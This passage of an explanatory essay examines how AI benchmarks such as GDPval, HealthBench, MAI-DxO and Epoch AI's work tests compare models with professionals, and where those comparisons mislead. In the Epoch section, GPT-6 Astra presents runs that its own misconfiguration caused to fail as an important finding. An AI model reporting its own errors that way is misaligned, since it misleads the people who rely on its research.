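GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models than on other companies' work, which fits the evidence that LLM judges can favour output like their own. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. A GDPval score from experts is therefore better evidence than the same score from the automated grader. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 labels its GDPval figures only "wins or ties", which does not show which kind of grader was used.

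### What a loss costs

A win rate counts a slightly weaker deliverable and a dangerous one as the same loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In 23% of the ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better after all. In about 29%, the expert judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which the expert judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In most of the rest, the expert found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

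GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, and about 17% of all its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. Any unfit deliverables that won would add to that 17%. On this evidence, GPT-5 produced usable work far more often than it beat a professional. But about one deliverable in fifty was catastrophic, and an employer might care more about that than about the win rate.

The researchers also estimated how much time a model would save. Suppose a model takes $M$ minutes, an expert takes $R$ minutes to review the result, and the expert redoes the whole task in $H$ minutes whenever the model's version isn't good enough. If the model's version is good enough with probability $w$, the expected time is

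$$M+R+(1-w)H$$

Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but its win rate was 39%. If a professional reviews every deliverable and redoes the inadequate ones, the expected time is about 360 minutes per task, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the same review time, it would be about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise inadequate work, which is optimistic because two experts so often disagree. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that reviewers miss.

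### Which professionals, and which work

Each GDPval request explains what to do and includes the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to figure out the task and find the files themselves. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

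Results are very different on the Remote Labor Index, another comparison with paid professionals, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's and of a quality that a client would accept. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. The best score when the index came out was 2.5%.

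Both benchmarks count a tie in the model's favour, yet GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on one and 6.3% on the other. Stricter evaluators may explain part of the lower score, but it is probably due more to the projects, many of which require 3D models, video or sound, which language models handle much less well than documents. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model matches professionals on most tasks, even though the same model fails at nearly all freelance projects.

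*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to GDPval's choice of work, which is that GDPval chose its industries by their share of the US economy. Kan and colleagues argue that AI's effects are much less evenly spread, and that a test of leading models should concentrate on the fields where such models matter most. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the leading models, but we could learn even less from its results about professionals in general.

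### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, replaces the professional's finished work with a list of criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes it as 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by physicians. In all, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. A model writes the next reply in a conversation, and an LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do:

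$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all the criteria the reply meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose someone writes that they have had severe chest pain for an hour. The physicians award 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining why and 4 for saying what to do while waiting. They take away 8 for suggesting that the person wait to see if the pain passes. The reply "Call an ambulance now" earns 10 of the 18 available points, or 56%. A long reply that does all three but adds that mild pain can wait gets the same score, because it earns 18 points and loses 8, even though it could kill someone.

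In real cases the points may be better chosen, but a list of criteria still favours replies that cover a lot. The list also works like a reference, because a correct and useful remark gets no points if the physicians didn't think of it, and a mistake loses none unless a criterion covers it. HealthBench therefore measures how closely a reply follows physicians' views of a good reply. That is closer to correctness than word overlap is, but the test doesn't track whether the advice helped any patients.

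OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies. These physicians could search the web but not use AI tools, and their replies scored lower than the models'. Other physicians started from replies by September 2024 models and improved on them. When physicians started from replies by April 2025 models, their versions scored no better than the originals.

The physicians who improved the 2024 replies must have known things that those models had left out, so physicians working alone scored low partly because they wrote less. Doctors seldom write long essays to patients, and a doctor who is unsure can ask a question and wait for the answer.

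The result for the 2025 models is harder to dismiss, because those physicians had a full draft and only had to improve it. Either they had little to add, or they made improvements that the criteria did not reward. A blind comparison of the replies by physicians could help distinguish these explanations.

Averages can also hide occasional bad replies. According to the survey, leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A fair comparison would need the same worst-case figure for physicians, who also give bad replies sometimes.

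### Microsoft's diagnostic study

A diagnosis is easier to check than advice. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and generalist physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

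In each simulated case, the physician or the system started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and decided when to give a final diagnosis. This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because a doctor sees a test's result only after ordering it. Microsoft also estimated what the tests would cost.

In the 2025 version of the test, one language model held the case file and answered the questions. Another rated how well the final diagnosis matched the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. Judging was easier here than it is for essays, because the LLM judge was given the confirmed answer and only had to decide whether two names or descriptions referred to the same disease.

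The physicians' working conditions changed their score considerably. In the 2025 version, covered in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. The 2026 study included physicians who could use textbooks and the web, the Korean news site iNews24 reported (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*).

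| Hard published cases | What physicians could use | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | No reference materials | 19.9% | 85% |
| 2026 study | No reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 study | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |

The system is 3.7 times as accurate as the physicians in the second row and 2.3 times as accurate as those in the third. The third row is the fairer comparison because doctors can normally look things up. The system still leads there by 47 points, far more than small changes in the method could explain.

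A more serious objection, raised by TechCrunch, is that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and neither took part. A generalist who saw one of these patients would probably refer them to someone else. The comparison also leaves out the doctors who treated the real patients, although the journal could publish a confirmed diagnosis only because someone had eventually found it, often after many weeks and with the help of several departments. The 36% is the score of generalists working alone on cases chosen for their difficulty, and does not show how often hospitals solve such cases.

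Dominic King, a vice president at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). For a patient who can't get to a specialist, a lone generalist may well be the right comparison. Revell (2026) keeps the important word "generalist" in the headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

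The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice than the published cases because they are less unusual and generalists see many such patients. The system also cannot have been trained on journal reports of them, whereas a language model's training data may include some of the published cases. The lead on the emergency cases is smaller but still 33 points.

Another 2026 study of emergency cases found a narrower gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That model received each patient's information and history without having to ask for them. Both studies put the model ahead, but they also used different cases and different rules for what counted as correct, so their percentages are not comparable.

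These studies come closest to showing that a model is more correct than professionals, because the answer is a disease and not a preferred wording. But a final diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes an April 2026 study from Harvard Medical School in which language models were accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor uses this list early on to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out. A model that produced a poor list could still score well on final diagnoses if later tests pointed to the right answer.

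Accuracy also counts all wrong diagnoses equally, although mistaking sepsis for flu is much worse than the reverse. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### Epoch AI's work tests

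The research group Epoch AI instead asks whether it would accept a model's work from an employee. This approach began when one of its researchers tried to hand his own job over to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

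Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports on a second round the following month, in which again no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six models tested included the two that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks.

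A model can meet most requirements and still complete almost no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only $0.65^{10}\approx1.3\%$ of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which would raise this figure, but the easy requirements may also account for most of the points. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

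A single mistake can make a study's conclusion wrong, even if the code and write-up are excellent. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

### A fixed standard and a win rate

GDPval's win rate depends on the professional's deliverable as well as the model's. If both contain the same serious error, the model's can still win or tie. If both are good enough to send to a client, one may lose because its charts are less attractive. A fixed standard avoids both problems because each deliverable passes or fails on its own.

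A fixed standard isn't necessarily harder to meet than a comparison with a professional's work. About 60% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables lost to a professional's, but experts judged many of the losing deliverables acceptable. Epoch's standard is higher because it requires work that needs no further correction.

Epoch's own staff might also fail to meet that standard on some tasks if they had one attempt, no help and the same list of requirements. Employees also hand in drafts that colleagues send back, and they can usually ask questions while they work. The finding that no model met the standard shows that Epoch cannot yet leave these tasks to a model, but not that a model's first draft is worse than a typical employee's. Some of the examples suggest that it often is. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer made a clean and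 simple chart.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated. But if researchers remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail most of the tasks that are left. Results that don't also count the removed task will make models look less useful than they are.

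Epoch's tests are also small and come from one organisation, whose staff have particular tastes in charts and research, while GDPval covers far more occupations. But an employer deciding whether to hand over a task completely would learn more from running a test like Epoch's on its own work than from a win rate against professionals it doesn't know.

### Results that need no human reference

In a few fields, people can check whether a model's output is correct without comparing it with a person's. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange the argument looks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

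If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, the human baseline is everyone who tried, so the comparison doesn't depend on what a few crowdworkers were paid or whether they could zoom in. The model also can't have succeeded by giving the consensus answer, because there wasn't one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. People had already worked out the answers to the benchmark problems, so a high score shows that the model can solve problems that only a few specialists can. Its work on the open problems is a different kind of evidence, because it shows that the model can help find something no person had found.

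Games also have an external criterion, since the rules determine who wins. Mantell and Stewart report results for *Slay the Spire*, a video game about building a deck of cards. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. Top human players are still well ahead at the highest difficulty, where they win an estimated 85% of games, compared with 20% for the best model and 17% for GPT-6 Astra.

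Some comparisons need a human baseline even when they use an external criterion. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a program determines whether a player has completed a level. The head of the organisation behind it says that GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The program can confirm that the levels were completed, but the comparison with people depends on who the human players were and how much practice they had.

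Most professional work has no such check when it is delivered, though some gets one later. For example, GDPval's retail tasks include revenue forecasts. An expert can judge immediately which of two forecasts looks more professional, but no one can tell which is more accurate until the sales figures are in.
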